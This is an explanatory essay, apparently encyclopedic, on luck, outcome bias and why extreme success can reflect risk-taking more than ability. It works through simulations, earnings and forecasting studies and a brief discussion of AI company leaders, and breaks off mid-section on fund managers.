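# Luck, outcome bias and the rise of successful risk-takers to power

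## What does it mean to say that a success was lucky?

Luck is the part of a result that is not explained by skill or by the information available when the decision was made. Luck matters to the study of power because people who reach the top of business and finance have often taken large risks that paid off, and onlookers tend to treat the payoff as proof of good judgement. When people gain money, rank and authority according to how their past decisions turned out (selection by results), some winners will owe their position to ability and others to a gamble that happened to succeed. Some writers have raised this possibility about the heads of frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The argument combines several separate claims and relies on terms that people tend to confuse in ordinary speech.

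### Good decisions and good results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the story, and the man dies in another. The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the decision was equally good. The decision theorist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, held that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Many of their subjects judged the decision by its outcome anyway, which is called outcome bias.

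Results still provide some evidence. Someone who does not know what the physician knew can reasonably suspect, after a death, that the odds were worse than usual or that the physician overlooked something. A run of results can also teach an observer about the odds. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown make-up, where each draw reveals a little about the share of red cards. Draws from an ordinary deck, whose make-up is already known, reveal nothing new if each card is put back. Most careers resemble the unknown deck. An outsider rarely knows what odds a founder faced, so the founder's success carries some information, but it is hard to say how much.

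### The vocabulary of luck

Skill is a lasting ability that raises a person's average result over many comparable decisions. A good cook sometimes burns a dinner, but over a year the dinners are better on average than the neighbour's. To illustrate luck, Liu and De Rond (2016) imagine in *Good Night, and Good Luck* a man who escapes a fatal car crash because a phone call delayed him. He may have cursed the call when it came. They use the example partly to show that whether an event looks like good luck, bad luck or no luck at all can depend on when one judges it.

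*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) models success as a function of skill plus random noise, and treats the noise as luck. Luck's share of the variation in success, F, is the fraction that remains among people of equal skill. F is close to 0 if their results hardly differ, and close to 1 if their results differ as widely as those of the whole population. The formula assumes that the researcher has identified skill correctly and measured it precisely. In practice nobody does, so any unmeasured ability is counted as luck.

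Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. *An account of luck, fortune, and fate* (2026) argues that existing accounts are deeply flawed and proposes one based on whether skill brought the event about. This is one way to distinguish a person who stumbles on buried treasure from one who tracks it down.

Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £50 has an expected value of 50 pence. The same calculation shows why the bypass was a sensible choice. Without it, the man can expect to live ten more years. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive surgery, the operation gives him a 92% chance of fifteen more years and an 8% chance of none, for an average of 13.8 years.

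Variance measures how widely the possible results spread around that average. Suppose one road to the airport takes forty minutes every day, and another takes either twenty-five or fifty-five with equal chance. The averages match, but only the second road can make a traveller miss a flight. Risk appetite is the willingness to accept a wider spread, including heavy losses, for the chance of a large gain. Confino (2024) reports in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, explained his own appetite by saying that anyone who never misses a flight is arriving too early. That rule is defensible for flights, since missing one wastes an afternoon, but it works badly for bets where one loss leaves the bettor unable to continue.

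Luck does not carry over from one result to the next, so an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, a pattern called regression to the mean. Liu and De Rond describe how this misleads people who praise good performance and punish bad. They see performance fall after praise and rise after punishment, and conclude that harshness works, although chance alone would have produced the same pattern.

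Survivorship bias arises when an observer draws lessons from those who succeeded without seeing those who failed at the same thing. The owners of restaurants that have lasted twenty years will talk about long hours and a daring menu, but nobody interviews the owners of closed restaurants, who may have had both. *AI risk and survivorship bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same flaw in an argument that AI is probably safe because people once overestimated the dangers of technologies now in everyday use. Those technologies are a sample skewed towards safe ones.

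### A thousand people and three rounds

Suppose 1,000 people each start with 1 unit of money. In every round, 800 of them take a safe gain of 10%. The other 200 bet all their money, with a 30% chance of tripling it and a 70% chance of losing it all. Nobody has any skill or changes strategy. The average results are as follows.

| After round | Each cautious person holds | Gamblers still in | Each of them holds | Gamblers with nothing | Average over all 200 gamblers |
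|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 60 | 3 | 140 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 18 | 9 | 182 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.33 | about 5 | 27 | about 195 | 0.73 |

The bet is a bad one because it multiplies a stake by 0.9 on average (0.3 × 3), while the safe option multiplies it by 1.1. As a group, the gamblers have lost more than a quarter of their money by the end. Yet the five richest people are all gamblers, each with about twenty times as much money as a cautious person. A magazine writer profiling the five would correctly notice that they share a habit of bold, all-or-nothing commitment, but the 195 gamblers who ended with nothing had the same habit.

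Their record does not help them in the next round. The bet still fails 70% of the time, so three or four of the five can expect to lose everything. After a fifth round, there is about a 61% chance that no gambler has any money left, in which case the richest people are the cautious ones. Someone who surveyed the thousand after round three would probably draw very different conclusions about success from someone who surveyed them after round five.

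Among the 200 gamblers, selection by results favoured the lucky, because the five winners and the 195 losers made the same choice at the same odds, and no one could have named the five in advance. Across the whole thousand, it favoured gamblers, who made up a fifth of the population at the start and all of the top five at the end. A cautious person could not have been among them, because a steady 10% a round takes thirty-five rounds to reach 27.

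By the measure in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, knowing which option each person took leaves about 98.5% of the variance in final wealth unexplained. Risk-taking therefore barely predicts how rich people in this population become, even though one could predict without fail which group the very richest belong to. In *A normative theory of luck*, Liu and Tsay (2023) recount a similar result from the organisation theorist James March's 1991 model of competing firms. With enough competitors, the top performer is likely to be the firm whose performance has the highest variance, whatever its average. Denrell and Liu (2012) show in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the highest performers may not even have the highest expected ability.

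The two effects have different consequences for whoever hires the winners. A fund that puts one of the five in charge of its money gets only ordinary luck afterwards. It also gets a person who stakes everything on 30% chances, if the habit lasts. Observers appear to give some credit for the habit as well as for the result. *Bold or reckless?* reports an experiment in which 555 participants rated employees on 100-point scales. A worker whose risk failed scored 3.1 points higher for competence than one who avoided the risk, and a worker whose risk succeeded scored 21.0 points higher.

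Small changes to the example show how little one can infer from the top five alone. If the chance of winning rises to 0.4, the bet multiplies a stake by 1.2 on average, which beats the safe option. Gamblers still fill the top places, but the cautious have now chosen the option with the lower average return. So the presence of risk-takers at the top does not show that their bets were bad. If instead 20 of the 200 gamblers have real skill and win 60% of the time, while the rest win 30%, about nine people survive three rounds. Nearly half of them are skilled, compared with a tenth of the gamblers at the start. Success is then fair evidence of ability, even though every survivor also needed luck.

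Many real contests may look more like that last case. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019) simulated tournaments in which both talent and luck counted. Almost every final winner had above-median luck in nearly every round, but the winners also needed high talent, and the unlucky finalists were almost as talented. An able winner's success can therefore still be lucky, in the sense that others with similar ability who made similar choices got far less.

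The example also doesn't specify why the gamblers gamble. Some may know the odds and have a large appetite for risk, while others may be overoptimistic, believing that good outcomes are more probable than they are. Even a small error can matter. A person who puts the chance of winning at 37% instead of 30% will calculate that the bet beats the safe option, and will take it even without liking risk. Both kinds of gambler reach the top at the same rate. (Nate Silver, the statistician and forecaster, told Fortune that Bankman-Fried had both faults, being terrible at assessing risk and willing to gamble it all.) A person who knows the odds may also gamble because someone else bears part of the loss. If half of every lost stake is refunded, the original bet returns 1.25 on average to the person who makes it. *The fair reward problem* (2019) warns that a society that rewards success and limits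 the losses from failure can encourage gambling.

### The claim about AI leaders

Silver's 2024 book *On the Edge* raises the worry briefly by asking readers to imagine a habitual risk-taker like Bankman-Fried in control of AI, if one could do so much harm with a cryptocurrency exchange. The full argument is that extreme success reflects luck and risk-taking, but observers do not correct for this, so power goes to the successful. It also holds that their willingness to take risks persists once they are in office and affects how they handle catastrophic risk.

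Any of these can be false while the others are true. The success of a particular AI company may owe more to its founders' ability than to chance, or the founders may have risked much less than people say. Observers can correct for luck when they know how many people tried. An investor who has backed forty start-ups and seen thirty fail is better placed to do so than a reader of magazine profiles.

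But people can gain power without anyone judging their success. The gambler with 27 units can spend them even if everyone knows how he got them. When other people do decide who gets power, their choices depend on the circumstances. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) found that overconfident executives were more likely to become chief executive at firms with busy or entrenched boards. According to *Who shall succeed?*, boards that have fired a chief executive tend to choose a successor who is neither overconfident nor timid.

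In the thousand-person example, risk-taking persists by assumption, since the same 200 people bet in every round. Real winners have more to lose than they had at the start, and some may stop gambling. Luck by definition does not persist, which is why the argument about AI leaders depends so heavily on risk appetite and overoptimism. Even a lasting appetite for financial risk might not extend to risks that fall on everyone else.

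Catastrophes can also happen with no gambler in charge. A near miss is an event that avoided disaster only by chance, and Liu and De Rond trace the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to the practice of counting near misses as successes. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about extinction from AI, comes close to the selection argument. It says that the people who founded AI companies were those who had found a way to convince themselves that everything would be fine. That would be selection for overoptimism at the moment of founding, before any gamble had paid off. But the essay denies that the people in charge are especially reckless. It says that founders of bold start-ups routinely overrate their chances, and that the difference with AI is how much worse the consequences of failure would be.

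## How can the most successful be less able than the merely successful?

In the simplest case they can't be. Suppose that a salesperson's yearly sales equal skill plus luck, that both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), and that luck is unrelated to skill and equally variable for everyone. The best estimate of a person's skill is then

expected skill = average + k × (performance − average),

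where k is the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variances of skill and luck. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because k lies between 0 and 1 and so brings every estimate closer to the average. Say the staff sell 100 units on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 for skill and 20 for luck. Then k is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. Someone who sold 150 units has an expected skill of 110, and someone who sold 200 has an expected skill of 120. An employer who hopes for 200 again next year will probably be disappointed, but the person at the top is still the best candidate.

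The formula also shows how reaching a top position can come to indicate little about relative skill, even if nobody unfit reaches it. *Almost Random Careers*, a 1977 study by March and March that Liu and Tsay summarise, starts from the fact that selection removes the least skilled. After each round, those who remain are more skilled on average but differ less in skill. If earlier rounds had cut the standard deviation of skill among the sales staff from 10 to 3, k would fall from 0.2 to about 0.02. A salesperson who sold 100 units more than colleagues would then have an expected skill only about two units higher.

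March and March compared this idea with the careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin. The chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary between superintendents, as one would expect if they were about equally able, or if they differed in ways that school boards failed to notice. The argument requires that every candidate face the same criteria, and its conclusion is only that the winners are highly skilled but hardly more so than the people they beat. For the most successful to be *less* able than the people below them, something else has to differ.

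### When some people's results vary more than others'

Imagine two equally large groups. Steady performers draw their results from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and volatile performers from one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The mean stands for skill, so the steady performers are more skilled. The table shows how many people in each group pass a given threshold.

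| Threshold | Steady performers who pass | Volatile performers who pass | Volatile per steady performer | Expected mean of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 16% | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 98 | 0.005 |

A threshold of 1 is half a standard deviation above each group's mean, so each person has a 0.31 probability of passing it. To pass 4, a steady performer needs a result 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a volatile performer needs one only 2 above. Volatile performers therefore outnumber steady ones by about 98 to 1 among those who pass 4. The expected mean of someone who passes 4 is close to 0, compared with 0.25 for the whole population. With 1,000 people in each group, about 23 volatile performers would pass, and there would be roughly a one in five chance that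 at least one steady performer would.

Volatile performers would still fill the top if the steady group's advantage in skill were larger, because their results are more spread out, but the threshold would have to be higher. Skill falls at the top of this table only because the volatile performers are also less skilled. If half the people in each group had the higher mean and half had the lower, those with results above 4 would have an expected mean of about 0.32, somewhat better than average. So with normal distributions, the claim that the most successful people are less able than average depends on a link between low skill and high variance.

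There are reasons to expect such a link in some contests. Liu and Tsay point out that a firm with a low average performance has a motive to take excessive risks, because it could not otherwise finish first. Forecasting may be another case. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor forecasting ability.

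In James March's 1991 model, as Liu and Tsay describe it, each firm draws its performance from a normal distribution, and firms differ in both mean and variance. The most variable firm tends to win because of the number of rivals. The more rivals a firm has, the better the best of them is likely to do, and the firm must beat that performance to win.

The effect is already large with modest numbers. Against one steady rival, a volatile firm from the table finishes first 41% of the time, less than an even share of 50%. Against nine steady rivals, the same firm finishes first 17% of the time, compared with an even share of 10%. Against ninety-nine, it finishes first 7% of the time, compared with an even share of 1%.

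March's result applies to contests that reward whoever comes first. When survival depends on staying out of the bottom places, high variance is a disadvantage. If everyone who scores below −2 must leave, 16% of the volatile performers leave but only 0.6% of the steady ones. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, describe earlier models in which selection works against firms that keep adapting, because adaptation makes their results more variable in the short run even though it would raise their average in the long run. A business career usually involves both kinds of contest, because a person has to avoid ruin for long enough to reach the stage where a spectacular result decides who wins.

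### Early luck that feeds on itself

High variance can come from self-reinforcing success as well as from a taste for gambling. An early success can bring attention, money and better colleagues, all of which make the next success more likely. Denrell and Liu built their 2012 model around this process. According to Liu and Tsay, performance depends on skill and on the strength of the reinforcement, and people differ more in reinforcement than in skill. Small chance differences at the start can then grow until they outweigh differences in ability.

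A simple example shows how this can put the most able people just below the top. Suppose 2,000 people each play 50 games. Half of them are able and win 60% of the games that depend on skill, and the other half are ordinary and win 40%. For half of each group, every game is a separate test of skill, but for the rest only the first game is. Those who win it get so much help that they win all the later games too, and those who lose it never win.

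At the end, 500 people have a perfect record of 50 wins, and about 300 of them (60%) are able. Among the people with between 30 and 49 wins, about 280 are able and only about two are ordinary, so about 99% of this group is able. Failure is just as unreliable a sign of ability, because 40% of the people who never won a game are able.

If everyone now moved to a new game in which nobody had a head start, the people with perfect records would win 52% of the time and the group below them about 60%. Liu and Tsay see a similar pattern in pop charts.

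Able and ordinary people are equally likely to get the reinforcement here, so low skill is not linked to high variance, and the top group is still somewhat more able than the whole population. It is less able than the group below because a perfect record reflects the result of one game, while a record of 35 wins reflects the results of fifty. This outcome depends on reinforcement being stronger for some people than for others, and on observers being unable to tell who had it. A talent scout who knew which careers had grown from a single early hit could count each of those careers as one success.

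### When further selection lowers average skill

Denrell and colleagues removed even these differences between people. Their main simulation has 50 firms, each equally likely to have a skill of 1 or 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck. Every firm draws its luck from the same distribution once, on entry, and keeps it for life. In each period the worst-performing 10% leave and new firms replace them. One would expect the share of highly skilled firms to keep rising.

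When luck is normally distributed, the share of highly skilled firms among the survivors rises over time. This changes when luck has a long tail, meaning that enormous values occasionally occur. When Denrell and colleagues drew luck from a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, also known as the Cauchy distribution, the share rose at first but later fell back to nearly 50%, where it had started. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20.

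If a firm's luck lasts its whole life, its long survival shows only that its performance is above a very high threshold. The results below show how much such a high performance tells us about skill for each of the two distributions in the simulation.

| Performance above | Highly skilled, if luck is normal | Highly skilled, if luck is long-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
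| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

To score above 5, a firm with no skill needs a luck term above 5, and a skilled firm needs one above 4. Under the normal distribution, luck above 4 is about 110 times as common as luck above 5, so nearly every firm that scores above 5 is skilled. Under the long-tailed distribution, it is only about 1.2 times as common, so one point of skill makes little difference to a firm's chances of scoring that high.

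Denrell and colleagues prove a general version of this using the hazard function h, which is the density of luck at a given value divided by the probability of exceeding that value. It measures how quickly firms drop out as the threshold rises. At a threshold x, unskilled firms drop out at the rate h(x), but skilled firms drop out at h(x − 1), because their skill supplies one of the points they need. If the hazard function always rises, as it does for the normal distribution, unskilled firms always drop out faster, and selection keeps raising average skill. If it eventually falls, skilled firms will at some point drop out faster.

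Skilled firms can be more likely to fail in later rounds than unskilled ones because of which firms survive the early rounds. The only unskilled firms left are those that had enormous luck, and they are now far above the threshold. Skill has protected many firms that had only moderate luck, and they are the next to fail as the threshold rises.

The result requires luck to last from one period to the next. When Denrell and colleagues let firms draw new luck in every period, the share of highly skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions. Each period was then a separate test, and the early tests remained informative about skill because they did not demand extreme performance. Luck does not have to carry over completely, however. In simulations that removed 35% of firms per period, the decline in that share still appeared when 90% of a firm's performance carried over to the next period.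 At 80%, the share rose and then levelled off.

Skill must also have a limited effect compared with luck. Someone who averages 15 seconds in the 100-metre sprint will never run under 10 by luck, as Denrell and colleagues point out, but a trader with no special ability can have a spectacular year. Their simulations suggest that average skill keeps rising with success if skill has a long tail, meaning that a few people are vastly better than everyone else.

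Finally, the threshold must keep rising, which happens when firms have to beat one another to survive. If every firm above a fixed threshold survives, the share of highly skilled firms never falls.

A market with strong network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, could meet all four conditions. Denrell and colleagues suggest that the average research ability of the surviving firms there may rise at first and later decline. An early hit gives a firm a large base of users, and that advantage persists whether or not the firm is good at research. But they add that successful firms have more money to spend on improving themselves, and if they use it well, the survivors may end up the most skilled.

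The result is less dramatic than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the surviving firms' performance rises throughout, so an investor who only wants them to keep doing well where they are has no reason to mind the decline in their skill. The decline matters to someone who wants to copy their methods, or who expects them to succeed at something new where their early luck won't help. Second, their skill falls only towards that of an average newcomer, never below it. Of the models discussed so far, only those that combine low skill with high variance put below-average people at the top.

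### Talent and luck over a simulated career

Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, simulated the 40-year working lives of 1,000 people to find out who gets rich. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital. Talent, their word for skill, lies between 0 and 1 and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. During the simulation, 500 events move at random, half lucky and half unlucky. A person who meets an unlucky event loses half their capital. A lucky event doubles it, but only with a probability equal to the person's talent.

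In one typical run, the richest person finished with 2,560 units of capital and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than 1 unit. The 20 richest people held 44% of all the capital. Across 100 runs, people with talent above 0.8 came first only 3% of the time. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that the most talented people almost never reach the top and that mediocre but luckier people overtake them.

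The 3% is less striking than it looks, because only about 2.3% of the population has a talent above 0.8. Pluchino and colleagues also ran the simulation 10,000 times, and the richest person's talent averaged 0.667, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Given the distribution of talent in the population, this implies that a person with a talent of 0.8 was about three times as likely to come first as a person with a talent of 0.6. Pluchino and colleagues accept that talent improves an individual's chances, and explain that moderately talented people win so often because there are so many of them.

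"Talent vs Luck" goes too far in treating the shape of the winners' talent distribution as proof that luck matters more than talent. The distribution is a bell curve that peaks at a medium-high talent, and according to the paper it would keep rising if talent were the main cause of success. But very talented people are rare, so there would be a peak, at around 0.92, even if the most talented person won every time. The winners' actual average of 0.667 is better evidence for luck. Even so, the richest people in this model are more talented than average, and none of these results shows that they are less talented than the moderately rich.

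Luck dominates in large part because people get so few chances. In the typical run, the average person met only 1.35 lucky events in 40 years. One extra standard deviation of talent therefore added about 0.14 of a doubling in wealth over a career, while the richest person ended eight doublings above everyone's starting wealth. If people had met twenty lucky events each, talent would have had far more chances to affect their wealth.

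All three researchers also worked on *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions*, whose tournament model gives talent a much bigger role. A million people compete in groups of ten over six rounds, and only the best in each group advances. Performance is a weighted average of talent, which stays fixed, and luck, which is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each person in each round. In one version, where the two had equal weight and talent had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, practically everyone who got through five rounds had a talent above 0.8.

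Both models contain plenty of luck, but the tournament limits how much it can help. When talent and luck have equal weight, a person with a talent of 0.6 can never score more than 0.8, and a person with a talent of 0.95 beats that score with any luck above 0.65. In the career model, each lucky event can double what a person already has, so there is no comparable limit on what a lucky person of average talent can achieve.

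Luck also doesn't carry over between rounds of the tournament. To win, someone of ordinary talent would have to be very lucky in round after round, against opponents who are better each time. For the same reason, selection kept working in Denrell and colleagues' simulations when firms drew fresh luck. In the career model, by contrast, people keep what they gain in a good decade without having to pass another test.

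The number of very talented entrants also matters. With a standard deviation of talent of 0.2, about 16,750 of the million entrants have a talent above 0.9, more than enough to fill the ten places in the final. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 31 do. Many of them lose early, so the finalists are noticeably less talented.

The tournament model reproduced results from the Olympic 100 metres well when luck had a weight of only 4% for men and 6% for women. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* treats the 4% as a lower limit for other fields, since athletics officials work hard to keep chance out of sprints. Few business careers are so well protected from luck. A founder's path is closer to the career model, because a founder may get only one or two serious opportunities and the proceeds of the first help to pay for the second. Promotion within a large company looks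 more like a tournament, but only if each new post tests people afresh. If promotions depend partly on a candidate's whole record, an old lucky result counts again at every stage.

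## How much of extreme success in real markets and careers is luck?

Nobody can rerun a founder's career many times to see how often it would end in a fortune. Researchers have done almost exactly that with songs, but songs have little in common with companies. Studies of people whose work is more like a founder's have to estimate luck from careers that each happened only once, so their results depend more on assumptions.

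### Songs, posts and pop careers

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment known as Music Lab. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between the final charts came from chance and from visitors following one another.

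Showing visitors the download counts made the hits bigger and the charts harder to predict. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity. The researchers measured quality by the choices of visitors who saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. He wrote that one of the five best songs had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. A song picked at random would have about a 10% chance.

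Music Lab has a clean design, but its visitors risked nothing and its bands had no marketing. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, the source of the luck measure F, also tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter, where people were competing for real attention. Its models used information about the users, the content and how the same content had done before, and the best explained less than half of the variance. An earlier study of Twitter had explained about a third, and the past success of the person posting was by far its most useful predictor.

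Forecasts improve a lot once a post has begun to spread, but by then the forecaster is using early success to predict later success. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* calls this a "peeking strategy" and points out that it gives no guidance on how to make something successful. Venture investors also peek when they fund a company because its user numbers are already growing. They can make good money this way without knowing whether the founder caused the growth.

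Musicians resemble founders more than single posts do, because they try again. Liu and Tsay describe an analysis of 8,297 acts that appeared in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. For acts that reached the top 20, the next single was predicted to peak between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single, so Liu and Tsay advise record companies to sign them instead. With ordinary regression to the mean, all successful acts would fall back, but the biggest stars would still do best. Here the top-20 acts had a worse predicted rank than those that peaked between 22 and 30, which fits the models in which early luck compounds. Their example is the Korean singer PSY, whose "Gangnam Style" spread by word of mouth on a scale nobody foresaw.

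Luck may not be the whole explanation, since an act could have used its best material on the hit. A record company might also reasonably prefer the less reliable act, even if its average chart rank is worse, because one number-one single can earn more than many that peak at 25.

The pattern also differs between fields. Liu and Tsay asked academics in management and psychology which papers had the most impact, then compared the votes with the papers' citations. Papers with more citations got fewer votes only within the moderately highly cited range, and mainly in management. They attribute this to mediocre papers that reached that range through early luck, such as having a famous author. Their survey was exploratory, but it is a reason not to assume that the greatest success is always the weakest evidence of quality.

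### Do the highest earners have the highest ability?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average cognitive ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Ability also levelled off in the most prestigious occupations, though less sharply.

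The men took the test at 18 or 19, before their careers could have influenced the result. According to the extract in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023), the sample was limited to men with eleven years of labour market data centred on age 40. The top 1% of this sample is only about 590 men. The test scored them from 1 to 9, so it cannot distinguish an able man from an exceptional one if both score 9.

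The University of Amsterdam (2023), in announcing the study, quoted the view that luck and social background probably play a major role at the top. It also noted that the study covered only cognitive skills, and only men in Sweden. Skill here includes more than cognitive ability, so a man who earned a fortune through patience or persuasiveness would look lucky in these data.

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found no plateau in test scores among top earners in Finland, using data very similar to Sweden's. It compared men's military test scores with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, including a group of 336,000 men with complete records. The Finnish and Swedish curves were very similar up to the top tenth of earners, where the Finnish curve became steeper. In the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest score on the nine-point scale, while the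 share of Swedish men with the highest score fell steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings.

The Finnish army also gives conscripts a personality test of 218 yes-or-no questions, covering traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead. Scores rose with earnings in much the same way. The top earners scored well on both tests, which weakens the idea, at least in Finland, that they had made up for ordinary intelligence with other strengths.

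Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö then published a comparison of more than 350,000 men in Finland and more than 350,000 in Norway. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that the top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher on IQ tests than median earners. The lowest scores were almost absent among top earners, and average scores again rose most steeply with earnings at the top.

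Terviö could not explain why Sweden should differ, and he could not think of an economic mechanism that would make the two labour markets so different. He suggests that the countries may draw the line between earnings and capital income differently, which would matter most for the rich, or that some future high earners in Sweden may not have tried hard on the test. Liu and Tsay cite the Swedish result as a case of the highest earners being less able than those below them, but they give it too much weight given the data from Finland and Norway.

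The two sides disagree about how much test scores rise with earnings among top earners, but much less about how high those scores are. If earnings followed test scores exactly, the top 1% of earners would score about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. In all three countries, they scored closer to 1 standard deviation above it. So factors other than measured ability matter a great deal in deciding who earns the most, but they include effort, family background and choice of occupation as well as luck.

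None of this evidence is directly about founders, whose fortunes come mostly from rising share values that earnings data leave out. A top 1% that includes thousands of men also consists largely of well-paid professionals.

### Forecasters who called the big one

A founder bets on a future that most people do not expect, much like a forecaster who disagrees with the consensus. Denrell and Fang argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event is likely to have low average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts. Extreme events are rare, so anyone who takes all the available information into account will seldom predict one. The people who do predict them tend to overreact to whatever signal they receive.

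An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the success of new products is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a "hit" is any product above 2. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to the product's true success plus random error. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the best forecast shrinks the signal by half, so a careful forecaster predicts a hit only when the signal exceeds 4. An impulsive forecaster uses the signal itself as the forecast and predicts a hit whenever it exceeds 2. A third forecaster is as careful as the first but better informed, with an error half as large. The table shows each forecaster's results over 10,000 products, about 228 of which are hits.

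| Forecaster | Hits predicted | Correct predictions | Share of predictions that are correct | Average squared error over all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | 786 | 145 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Careful | 23 | 14 | 61% | 0.5 |
| Careful and better informed | 127 | 91 | 72% | 0.2 |

The impulsive forecaster makes about ten times as many correct bold predictions as the careful one, with the same information and twice the average squared error. Even the better-informed forecaster makes fewer than the impulsive one. Ranking forecasters only by their correct bold predictions therefore puts the worst one first. Counting the failed bold predictions too, as in the fourth column, corrects this. A correct bold prediction would be a sign of skill if forecasters differed only in how well informed they were and all used their information sensibly.

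Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments, both of which gave results consistent with the model, and in professional economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation for the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell told Warwick Business School that the participants who made wild predictions were more tolerant of risk and of being non-conformist. If so, a bold forecast that proved correct would partly reflect the forecaster's appetite for risk, though Denrell's remark is a summary without figures.

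The *Wall Street Journal* data ran from July 2002 to July 2005. According to *That guy who called the big one*, Denrell and Fang called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record on extreme outcomes had a worse record overall. The analyst with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) adds in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the economists closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate.

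Sung Won Sohn, one of the successful outliers, predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the two preceding periods. A single jeans maker is weak evidence about the US price level, and a forecaster who gives it much weight is acting like the impulsive forecaster in the example.

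The markets blog Daily Speculations criticised the study for using only three years of data, which were already old, and asked whether the researchers had chosen the period selectively. It also objected to the measure of extreme forecasts as unfamiliar, and argued that the measure's 0.53 correlation with average forecast error would arise naturally by chance.

The second objection has some basis, because people who often depart from the consensus usually make larger errors. But a *correct* extreme forecast lowers a person's average error. If those who made the most of them still had the largest errors, their other forecasts must have been bad, as Denrell and Fang claim. The short period is a bigger problem. All the forecasters were predicting the same interest rates and inflation, so three years contain only a few surprises however many people take part. If most of those surprises happened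 to be on the high side, an economist could have made several correct extreme forecasts just by always expecting high inflation. The finding needs to be tested on a longer record that includes several economic periods.

Denrell extends the argument to entrepreneurs, who may "hit it big with one idea" and then find that people want their advice on everything else. The same caution applies to the head of an AI company whose reputation rests on one bold prediction. But founders and their investors are not paid for average accuracy. Suppose backing a product costs 1 and a hit returns 10. The impulsive forecaster in the table then makes a profit of 664, and the careful one only 117. A careful investor who knew those payoffs would not wait for a forecast above 2, and would back nearly the same products as the impulsive forecaster. So a poor forecaster can be a good investor, provided each failure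 costs little.

### Fund managers and chief executives

Fund managers produce a return every month, so good and bad luck have more chance to cancel out. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French (2010) examined 3,156 US share funds between 1984 and 2006. Even if no manager had any skill, about 70 of these funds would beat their benchmark by at least two standard errors. Fama and French therefore removed each fund's average excess return and drew months at random from what remained, simulating thousands of histories in which no fund had any real advantage. They compared the spread of results in these histories with the actual spread.

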